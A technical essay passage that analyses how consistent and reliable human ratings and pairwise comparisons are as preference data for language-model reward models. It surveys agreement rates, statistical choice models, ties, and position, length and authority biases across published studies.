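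However, they assigned the categories by interpretation, and other readings are possible. An adequate greeting could deserve 50 because it is ordinary or 100 because nothing is wrong with it. Someone who wavers between those standards is unsure how to use the scale, which is not quite the same as having no preference. Neither standard explains the 10, though. Also, after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two responses from the same model, and short replies will sometimes be identical. Some of the 44 cases may therefore be two copies scored in the same turn rather than one exchange that a person judged on two occasions.

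Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They take the link between content and category as support for their scheme, but the link is partly built in because they had used the content to decide whether a real preference was plausible. Because they examined only inconsistent scores, the 25 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

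The PluriHarms analysis tests how sensitive ratings are to wording. Three of the seven pairs contained what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 16.7 percent of judgments on these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Equivalent pair | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
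| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The last two pairs have similar rates of large disagreement but different kinds of error. For the app, some people rated one wording higher and some the other, and the averages barely differed, so this looks like noise that more raters would remove. For the reactor, one wording scored 15 points higher on average, and one person gave the two versions 100 and 0. More raters would not remove that gap. It may not be an error, though, because a single researcher judged the pairs equivalent, and someone else might see a real difference between the two requests.

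Screening out inconsistent people in advance looks difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether 14 traits, including age, education, politics and psychological measures, predicted inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms annotators. They found no clear predictor, though they could not rule out small effects. They also measured inconsistency differently here, grouping prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and dividing the variance of a person's scores within a theme by the variance in random sets of that person's scores. PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and serious prompts, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them could look inconsistent. The finding is therefore weak evidence about who would give the same item two different scores.

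### Can noise models or attention checks solve this?

One objection is that developers can already handle unreliable scores. A reward model could estimate how erratic each annotator is and how hard each item is to judge, and give less weight to scores that are probably noisy.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such noise models exist, but argue that their own categories need different treatment. A single noise term can't separate non-attitudes, which contain no information about what someone values, from constructed preferences, which contain some as long as the wording stays fixed. They also found that less consistent annotators gave lower harm scores on average, whereas noise models usually assume that errors aren't biased in either direction. Filtering those annotators out changed the majority verdict on some prompts.

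This reply is only partly convincing. A model that gives almost no weight to scores for greetings has in effect excluded them, so it may not need a separate category for non-attitudes. The evidence of a lean towards lower scores also rests on the questionable measure of variance within themes. The reactor prompts are a better argument, because if wording shifts the average, a model fitted to ratings from only one wording cannot detect the shift, however many noise terms it includes.

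A simpler explanation is that people weren't paying attention. If so, developers could remove those who fail attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues disagree because inconsistencies persist among people who pass such checks and score clear-cut items consistently, and because inconsistency varies with content and wording. But people who pass a check may still not read every later item, and a single careless click can turn a 100 into a 0.

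Screening raters seems to leave most of the variation in scores. Broukhim and colleagues excluded everyone who preferred a nonsensical response in an initial test, about 9 percent of the text group, and the reliability of a single score was still only 0.24. Some of the remaining variation will be differences in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend measuring instability directly by repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. This would show how much a person's scores for the same item vary, but not why.

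### What a score adds to a choice

Kirk and colleagues used scores partly because a researcher can turn scores into a ranking but not a ranking into scores. A participant might give four responses 8, 10, 12 and 15, or 85, 88, 92 and 95. The rankings are the same, but in the first case the participant thinks all four are terrible. A developer deciding whether a model is good enough to release, or whether a prompt is harmful enough to refuse, needs the absolute scores.

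Scores also help explain split votes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each example and observed that people may favour different responses to an open-ended question even when their average scores are similar.

The drawback of an absolute level is that it includes the rater's severity. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are harder than rankings to compare between people, and that scoring is more demanding and so adds noise. When one person judges responses A and B by the same standard, severity cancels out:

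(quality of A + severity) − (quality of B + severity) = quality of A − quality of B.

A choice between two responses therefore avoids the problem of harsh and lenient raters.

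## Comparisons: choosing the better of two responses

When a rater chooses between two responses, the rater's overall harshness doesn't affect the result, but other sources of noise remain. The same person may pick A today and B next week, and this happens more often the closer the two responses are in quality. Two statistical models describe how this inconsistency depends on the difference in quality.

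### Why close pairs produce noisy choices

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the first model in 1927. Each time someone reads a response, it makes an impression equal to its true quality plus a random error, and the reader picks whichever response makes the better impression. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / (σ√2)),

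where q is true quality and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 is there because both responses contribute an error.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, write it as

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)),

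which is the formula given earlier for reward models in another form. With a suitable σ, the two models' probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point, so it rarely matters which one a developer uses.

Suppose response A, the warm landlord letter with the wrong total, scores 0, and response B, which is curt but correct, scores 0.5. Response C, a good letter with the right total, scores 3. People will then choose B over A 62 percent of the time and C over A 95 percent of the time.

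| Quality gap | Chance of choosing the better response | Chance that two people agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

A dataset containing only pairs like C and A would have 91 percent agreement. If half the pairs were like B and A, agreement would fall to 72 percent, even with the same annotators working just as carefully. An agreement rate therefore depends on which pairs a developer put in the dataset.

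Real data show the same pattern. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model, and about 80 percent of the easiest, where one came from a model and the other from a person. They agreed on about 95 percent of pairs they had discussed, but those judgments were not independent. *GDPval* (2025), in which industry experts compared AI models' work with a professional's, also found the highest agreement for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from the human's.

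Raters should therefore agree less often when developers compare strong models with each other. Leaderboards usually convert Bradley–Terry scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a one-point difference in reward equals about 174 points. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) ranks models by researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions. In January 2026, OpenAI's o3 led Claude 4.1 Opus by 25 points and Llama 4 Scout by 322, which implies that o3 would win 54 percent of votes against Claude and 86 percent against Llama. If every vote were an independent draw with those odds, two voters would agree 50 percent of the time when comparing o3 with Claude and 77 percent when comparing it with Llama. Actual agreement is probably higher, because two models that are similar on average can still give answers of very different quality to a particular question.

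### Agreement from 2019 to 2023

Low agreement was a problem from the start. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four short texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time and with the hired labellers less than half the time, which made it hard to check the labellers' work.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers compared responses in pairs, and researchers trained them on examples with immediate feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time. Labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with each other slightly less often than a separate group who had not taken it. The test was meant to find people who were sensitive to different groups' preferences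 and good at spotting harmful responses, so the lower agreement doesn't mean that it failed.

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers more freedom, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" meant. It selected them for the quality of their writing rather than the quality of their labels (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 questions.

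| Year | Source | Who agreed with whom | Treatment of ties | Agreement | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with each other | Best of four | about 60% | 25% |
| 2019 | Same | Researchers with labellers | Best of four | 38% and 46% on two tasks | 25% |
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with each other | Left out | 72–73% | 50% |
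| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened labellers; unscreened labellers | No rule given with the figures | 72.6%; 77.3% | 50% without ties |
| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | Weakest preferences left out of the dataset | about 63% | 50% |
| 2023 | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Graduate students and other experts | Third option | 63% | 33% |
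| 2023 | Same | Same | Left out | 81% | 50% |

The last two rows come from the same people and questions. Leaving out ties raises agreement by 18 points. Chance agreement doesn't fully explain the increase, because kappa, which corrects for chance, also rises from about 0.45 to 0.62. The ties were concentrated on the close pairs, where people disagree most.

The six models in MT-Bench ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, so many of the comparisons were easy for people. The study also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it agreed with people 70 percent of the time when the two models were most evenly matched and nearly 100 percent of the time when they were most unequal.

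### Forcing a choice or allowing ties

NVIDIA's comparison scale has no zero, so annotators can't rate two responses as equal. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues explain that they wanted to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look harder for small differences. But an annotator who looks hard and finds no difference must still pick a side, and the dataset then records an arbitrary choice as a preference.

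Allowing ties creates a different problem, because people disagree about how small a difference has to be before it counts as a tie. A simple extension of Bradley–Terry adds a threshold *c*:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B − c)) and P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A − c)),

with the remaining probability going to a tie. Suppose two annotators face a pair with a gap of 0.5. One has a threshold of 0 and never declares a tie. The other has a threshold of 1 and declares one 44 percent of the time. They will often give different labels even though they see the same quality in both responses.

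Annotators' thresholds for calling a tie seem to vary. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, individual annotators' tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7 percent. Annotators who called more ties agreed less with the group's ranking, which the researchers take as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences. But a tie gives less information about order than a choice does, so a ranking built from many ties would be noisier even if every tie were honest.

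Ties also make agreement figures hard to compare. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people who compared research ideas gave exactly the same answer 44 percent of the time, but chose opposite sides only 10 percent of the time. In the other 46 percent, one person declared a tie and the other didn't. The same judgments can therefore produce very different headline figures:

| Rule | Agreement |
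| --- | --- |
| Exact match, with a tie as a third option | 44% |
| Half credit when only one person declares a tie | 67% |
| Only pairs on which both people chose a side | at most 81% |
| Anything except opposite choices | 90% |

The third figure is a maximum because some of the exact matches may be shared ties, which that rule would leave out.

A scale of preference strength avoids part of this trade-off. Annotators have to look for a difference, but they can call it slight, and a researcher can decide later whether to treat slight preferences as ties.

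### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies cover longer and more specialised work. In *GDPval*, experts spent an average of 109 minutes on a first review and agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time, with half credit when only one of two experts called a tie. Choosing at random between a win, a loss and a tie would score 56 percent under that rule. When other experts re-examined cases in which a professional's work had been preferred to GPT-5's, about 23 percent of their ratings favoured GPT-5.

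*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had a panel of 105 researchers compare AI-generated research ideas. *AttuneBench* (2026) tested emotional intelligence in conversation and *SocialArena* (2026) tested social intelligence, each with three annotators per item. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), by contrast, had people apply a fixed four-part protocol that left little room for personal preference.

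| Source | What people compared | Treatment of ties | Agreement between two people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Answers to scientific questions | Allowed | 82% |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | Pairs judged by a fixed protocol | Two kinds of tie | 78% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports | Two-way choice | 71% |
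| *GDPval* | A model's work and a professional's | Half credit | 71% |
| *AttuneBench* | Emotional conversations | Two-way choice | 58% |
| *Ideation Arena* | Research ideas | Half votes | 57% |
| *SocialArena* | Social intelligence | Four labels | 57% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Research ideas | Third option | 44% |

(The 78 and 57 percent for the two studies with four labels follow from how often all three annotators, or two of the three, gave the same label.)

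The order of the rows partly reflects how researchers counted agreement. *SocialArena*'s 57 percent is far above the 25 percent expected from random choices among four labels, while *AttuneBench*'s 58 percent is barely above the 50 percent expected from two, and one pair of its annotators had a kappa of −0.02. *Ideation Arena*'s 57 percent looks almost as bad, but the study also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.60, which is hard to reconcile with that percentage unless most disagreements were between one rater who picked a winner and another who called a tie.

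Agreement also varied by subject. Within the research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. The experts used the same method throughout, so this is better evidence that subject affects agreement than a comparison between studies would be, although the arts reports may also have been closer in quality.

Averages can be stable even when individuals often disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertisements in AI responses, repeatedly split the data into random halves, and estimated preferences from each half. The split-half reliability was about 0.97. A bias that everyone shares would appear in both halves, however, so this result can't rule it out. In the summarization work, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

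### Asking the same person again

A split vote can come from noise or from differences in taste, and researchers can separate the two by asking the same people again.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal memories they had supplied. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

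| First answer | Same side three days later | Rate | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | ±12.7 points |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | ±17.9 points |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | ±10.6 points |

The margins come from the usual formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and put the overall rate between 57 and 79 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes that all 75 judgments are independent, but they came from ten people. The rates for strong and slight preferences differ by 15 points, with a margin of 22, so this sample can't show that strong preferences are more stable, although the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they are.

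Participants could answer "about the same", and the study counted a move from "slightly better" to that answer as a change, so the 68 percent also doesn't mean that people reversed themselves a third of the time. Someone who answered at random the second time would choose the same side 40 percent of the time, not 50.

Experts in the work by Zhao and colleagues were much more consistent. When they repeated a sample of 400 comparisons after at least two weeks, they gave the same answer 94 percent of the time. They were researchers who had received an hour's training, and they compared responses from different models, whereas each memory pair came from a single model. Either difference could explain the gap in consistency.

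These experts agreed with themselves 94 percent of the time but with a colleague only 82 percent. If all their disagreement were noise, the two rates would be about the same. So noise can account for roughly a third of the 18 percent of comparisons on which two experts differed. The rest seems to come from stable differences in what they know or value, which asking each expert again wouldn't remove.

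Agreement is not a ceiling on how well a model could predict people's choices, though researchers sometimes treat it as one. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls its 71 percent agreement a practical upper bound, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares its model's 72.8 percent accuracy with the 73.9 percent retest rate. The three experts were unanimous on 57.8 percent of the report pairs and split two to one on the rest, so a model that always sided with the majority would match 86 percent of individual choices (57.8 + ⅔ × 42.2). GPT-4 did something like this on MT-Bench, where it agreed with people on 85 percent of pairs without ties, while two people agreed with each other on 81 percent.

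### Position

Which response an annotator sees first, or on the left, may affect the choice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. With more than 7,000 pairs in which annotators preferred one response, that gap is too large to be chance.

Annotators might favour what they read last, or, as Wang and colleagues point out, stronger models might have written more of the second responses. The second response also scored higher for helpfulness more often, in 39.3 percent of pairs compared with 33.9 percent for the first. This seems to support the second explanation, but the annotators scored both responses just before choosing between them, so the order could have affected the scores too.

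The votes in Zhao and colleagues' study are a better test because the platform picks both models at random. Voters chose response A 9,107 times and response B 9,392 times, so B won 50.8 percent of the decided votes. That is about two standard errors from an even split, so any bias towards the second response is very small. In the aesthetic study, every annotator chose option A more often, between 52.8 and 70.0 percent of the time, but A may have been better more often.

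Even if the whole NVIDIA gap were position bias, the bias would add only about 0.13 points of reward (the natural logarithm of 41.6/36.5). In an evenly matched pair, that would raise the chance of choosing the response in the favored position from 50 to 53 percent. In a pair with a two-point gap, the chance of choosing the better response would change from 88 percent to 87 or 89 percent, depending on its position. Position therefore matters mainly for close pairs. As with ratings, averaging reduces the effect if the responses are shown in random order.

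### Length and formatting

To measure the pull of length, researchers add it to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γz)),

where *z* is how much longer A is than B and γ is the strength of the effect. Each extra unit of *z* multiplies A's odds of winning by e^γ. The table uses coefficients that Zhao and colleagues report for their own platform and three others.

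| Platform | γ for length | Odds multiplied by | Chance of winning an even pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciArena | 0.141 | 1.15 | 54% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Vision Arena | 0.27 | 1.31 | 57% |
| Search Arena | 0.33 | 1.39 | 58% |

Researchers usually make one unit of *z* equal to one standard deviation of the length difference. If that is the case here, being noticeably longer helps a response more than being shown second did in NVIDIA's data, except on SciArena, where the two effects are about equal. SciArena's coefficient may be smaller because its voters are experts or because the platform strips out bold text and bullet points, which often appear in longer responses.

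The effects in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were larger. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of headings multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.9, and an increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied them by 1.8. This analysis used only the 291 pairs with a "much better" verdict, which probably made the estimated effects larger by removing the noisiest choices.

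A longer answer often contains more of what the user asked for, and headings can make it easier to use, so not all of this is necessarily bias. These statistical models control only for what the researchers measured. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to pad a response without adding information and see whether people liked it more.

### Agreement with the user and signs of authority

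Someone who believes that two increases of 20 percent add up to 40 percent may prefer a response that confirms this. That could happen in Anthropic's data because each crowdworker wrote the messages and then chose between the replies. In a 2023 analysis of that data, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. A second annotator who didn't share the user's belief would probably be less biased toward such a response, but one who did would make the same mistake and agree with the first.

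People don't always prefer a response tailored to please them. In the memory study, participants preferred the answer without personal memories 41.9 percent of the time and the answer with them 38.7 percent. When the researchers told the model to use memories wherever it could, the figures were 49.3 and 34.6 percent. Answers that assumed more about the participant than the question warranted also tended to lose.

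Confidence is another cue. Hosking and colleagues reported in 2023 that an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors annotators noticed. References can have a similar effect. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. Anthropic hadn't expected them to check facts, and workers who didn't open a link could mistake it for evidence.

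On Search Arena, a general-purpose platform, irrelevant citations helped a response almost as much as citations that supported the answer (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Among the researchers who voted on SciArena, supporting citations helped a response (0.155), while irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it (−0.154). An AI model sorted SciArena's citations into these groups, so some will be misclassified, but the negative coefficient suggests that the researchers either checked the references or recognised them.

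### Choices that go in circles

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Real choices can break this rule, in which case they are called intransitive. Someone might prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its brevity.

Noise alone can produce circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If three responses are equally good, each of the three comparisons is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are circles, or 25 percent. If neighbouring responses are one point apart, the Bradley–Terry model predicts circles 13 percent of the time, and at three points apart, less than 1 percent. Only a rate above these predictions would suggest that people's preferences really are intransitive.

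Combined preferences can also form a circle when each annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual split is consistently two to one.

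Asking each person for a full ranking, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, prevents any one person's answers from forming a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), though a group's combined answers still can. It also produces comparisons quickly, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. But those pairs are far from independent, because they all come from one person's judgment of the same nine texts. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all its rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so the researchers kept all the pairs from each prompt together in training.

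## Ratings and comparisons collected on the same items

Developers often prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect people to be more consistent when they compare. The agreement figures given so far can't show whether this is true, because they come from different people judging different material. The few studies that collected both kinds of judgment on the same items provide better evidence, but their conclusions conflict, partly because their designs differ.

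### How often the two channels match

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people judge 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model. Some people saw one response at a time and scored it from 1 to 7. Others saw both responses and either chose one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments for each method and treated the response with the higher score as the one the raters preferred. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6 percent of pairs.

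| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons agreed on 40.6 percent of pairs and favoured opposite responses in only 14.2 percent (7.8 + 6.4). In another 45 percent, one produced a tie and the other didn't, so ties account for about three-quarters of the mismatches. When both favoured one response, it was the same one 66 percent of the time.

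Even so, the ratings and comparisons agree only weakly. They match on 40.6 percent of pairs, but would match on 33.1 percent by chance, given how often each produced each result. Kappa is therefore (0.406 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331), or about 0.11.

This low figure partly reflects differences between people. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the study of expert aesthetic judgments, describes the two sets of labels as coming from the same annotators, but the appendix by Bansal and colleagues lists 13 people who rated and a different 13 who compared. People who used the same channel didn't agree much either. When a fourth person compared the responses, their choice matched the verdict of the first three 62.7 percent of the time, with half credit if only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, the two channels match 63.1 percent of the time (40.6 plus half of 45). The match between channels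 should be higher than the match with a fourth person, because each channel's verdict combines three people's judgments. It is only slightly higher, so the channels probably differ, but by much less than a 60 percent mismatch suggests.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students both rate and compare responses from Anthropic's dataset. Two students judged each of 720 pairs, rating the responses from 1 to 5 and comparing them at a different time, in a new order. A student's ratings and comparison agreed 60 percent of the time and favored opposite responses 12 percent of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.50, compared with about 0.21 for the table above.

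Some of the remaining mismatch would have occurred even if the students had used the same channel twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their comparisons after three days made the same choice only 68 percent of the time. Without a similar figure for these students, we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the change of channel.

Ratings and comparisons agree most closely when one person gives both in one sitting. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators saw two responses together, scored each, and then chose between them. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference. But someone who has just given two responses a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second, so this is weak evidence that ratings would predict comparisons collected separately. NVIDIA had also removed outlying labels and the most disputed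 pairs before calculating the correlation.

Wang and colleagues also found a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal. They take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than a five-point scale. However, NVIDIA's filtering could produce a similar figure from noise. Annotators who see no difference between two responses but must pick one might call either "slightly better" at random. The filtering would then keep a preference only if the three labels it retains all match.

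| Annotators per pair | Chance that coin tosses leave a consistent preference |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 100% |

Each pair had three to five annotators, so 45.5 percent is well within the range that random choices would produce. Some of these preferences are surely real, since two equally helpful responses can differ in clarity or length, but we can't tell how many from this figure.

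### Whether people agree more when they compare

The students' direct comparisons were only negligibly more reliable than preferences inferred from their ratings, as measured by agreement between two people (weighted kappa was 0.40 against 0.38). The students had fewer ties when they compared, so they agreed exactly more often (59 percent against 54) but also made opposite choices more often (19 percent against 14).

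Comparisons had a clearer advantage in the painting study. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three types of painting, judged 150 works on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They rated every painting from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared paintings of the same type in pairs. Agreement between the specialists' rankings (Kendall's W) was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons had the higher W in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and aspect.

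*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of judging translations. In the standard method, a structured form of rating, a translator marks each error in one translation and classifies it by type and severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score. In the second, the translator chooses the better of two translations. In the third, the translator marks errors in two translations side by side. The same three professional translators judged each item in all three ways.

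The table puts the results in the most comparable form available. In every row, the ratings column shows agreement on preferences inferred from scores.

| Judges and material | Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, chatbot responses | Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Specialists, Chinese paintings | Kappa for several judges | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Translators, Chinese to English | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.24 |
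| Translators, English to German | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Agreement is higher for comparisons in every row, but the difference is more than trivial only for the painting specialists. Expertise alone doesn't explain this, since the translators were also professionals and their agreement barely rose when they chose between translations. They did agree more when they marked errors side by side, with alpha rising to 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.36 for English to German. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the gains in agreement are not statistically significant. They also collected the one-at-a-time annotations in 2023 and the others in 2024.

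How ties affect these figures depends on how finely people score. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, seven-point ratings produced more ties than comparisons did (41 percent versus 31). The translators' error-based scores, which can take many more values, produced fewer ties than comparisons did (7 percent versus 19 for Chinese to English). A coarse scale can hide a small difference in quality, and a very fine one can separate two texts only because the translator marked an error in one and overlooked it in the other.

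The students also tended to disagree on different items when rating than when comparing. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item contested if its two labels were at least three points apart. About 10 percent of items were contested for ratings and 13 percent for comparisons, and the two sets overlapped by only 25 percent. They conclude that disagreement depends more on how researchers ask than on the item.

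However, chance could produce the same overlap even if the channel made no difference. Suppose 40 percent of items are divisive, and the two students differ by three or more points on a random quarter of those each time they judge. Then 10 percent of items will look contested on each occasion, but only 2.5 percent will look contested on both, an overlap of 25 percent. The low overlap does suggest that few of the disputes came from stable differences in taste, because the same two students judged each item both times.

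Dsouza and Kovatchev also argue that ratings and comparisons may measure different things, because agreement between the two was weaker than agreement within either one. This pattern appears only after they drop the contested items, which raises agreement within each type of feedback almost automatically, as NVIDIA's filtering does. On the full data, students' ratings agreed with their own comparisons (0.50) more than students agreed with each other on either ratings or comparisons (0.38 to 0.40).

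### The extra work behind the extra agreement

For each aspect, each painting specialist gave 50 ratings but made 612 comparisons, half of the 1,225 possible pairs. Each painting therefore appeared in about 24 of a specialist's comparisons, and the researchers combined the specialist's comparisons into a ranking before calculating W. The ranking from ratings used only one score per painting, on a five-step scale. We would therefore expect W to be higher for comparisons even if a single comparison were no more reliable than a single rating.

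*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* describes a control for the number of judgments that converts each specialist's ratings into preferences on the same 612 pairs and measures agreement pair by pair, which gives the kappas of 0.31 and 0.37 in the table above. But this reuses each of the 50 scores about 24 times instead of collecting more judgments. It fairly tests only the narrower question of whether one direct comparison is more reliable than a preference inferred from two ratings. The direct comparison was more reliable in 12 of 15 cases, by a modest margin. A second control varies the number of specialists, but each still contributes either 612 comparisons or 50 ratings. The specialists also always rated first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

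Comparing took about 108 hours in total and rating took about 7. To see what more rating could have achieved, we can convert W into the average correlation between two specialists' rankings, which is (5W − 1) / 4 for five people. This gives 0.744 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings. By the T / (T + E) formula, the reliability of an average over five comparers is

0.744 / (0.744 + 0.256/5) = 0.94.

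Nine raters would reach the same level, since 0.621 / (0.621 + 0.379/9) is also 0.94. If the extra raters resembled the original five, the nine would need about 13 hours in total. This rough calculation suggests that ratings took much less time than comparisons to put these paintings in a reliable order.

Effort also matters in research on best–worst scaling, a form of comparison in which a person sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If someone picks A as best and D as worst, we know the order of every pair except B and C. An item's score is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst.

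Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used both methods to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. They collected 20 ratings per term on a nine-point scale and the same total number of best–worst judgments. They randomly split each set of judgments in half and correlated the two resulting rankings. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) explains that ordinary agreement measures don't suit best–worst scaling because when people disagree about which of two items is more intense, the items correctly end up with similar scores.

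The correlation between halves of the data was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling needed only 30 percent as many judgments to reach 0.95. But each of its judgments covers four terms, so at that point people had seen each term about 12 times in each half, compared with 10 times for ratings. Per reading of a term, the two methods were about equally reliable. Reading three extra words takes almost no time, but reading three extra chatbot responses could take several minutes, so developers are unlikely to get the same saving.

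The advantage was larger for phrases that are awkward to score. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and only 0.17 for ratings, though there were only 83 such phrases. People had read each phrase four times as often in the best–worst task. By the same formula as before, four times as many ratings would raise 0.17 to only about 0.45, so the number of readings doesn't explain the whole gap.

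Better rating tools may narrow the difference. *Baby Bear* (2024) tested several interfaces for rating the sentiment of reviews and found that a single slider was the fastest and among the most consistent. When only one person rated each review, slider ratings also came closest to a ranking built from repeated best–worst judgments.

### Accuracy when the answer is known

Agreement can't show which kind of feedback is more accurate. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, 2014) tested accuracy using questions that mostly had a correct answer. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. Advertising taglines and search results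 had no correct answer, so there they counted how often people disagreed.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% |

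Comparing had the lower error rate on every task. Apparently people don't compare two items by first scoring each one, or the error rates would be about equal. Scores can therefore be less informative than comparisons, even though anyone can turn scores into comparisons but not the reverse.

Pay may have exaggerated the gap. Both groups earned 20 cents, but estimating the distances between cities took 305 seconds and comparing them took 84, so some of the people giving estimates may have rushed. The time saving is also smaller than it looks, because the people comparing answered half as many questions. On taglines, a comparison took longer than a score, about 50 seconds versus about 34.

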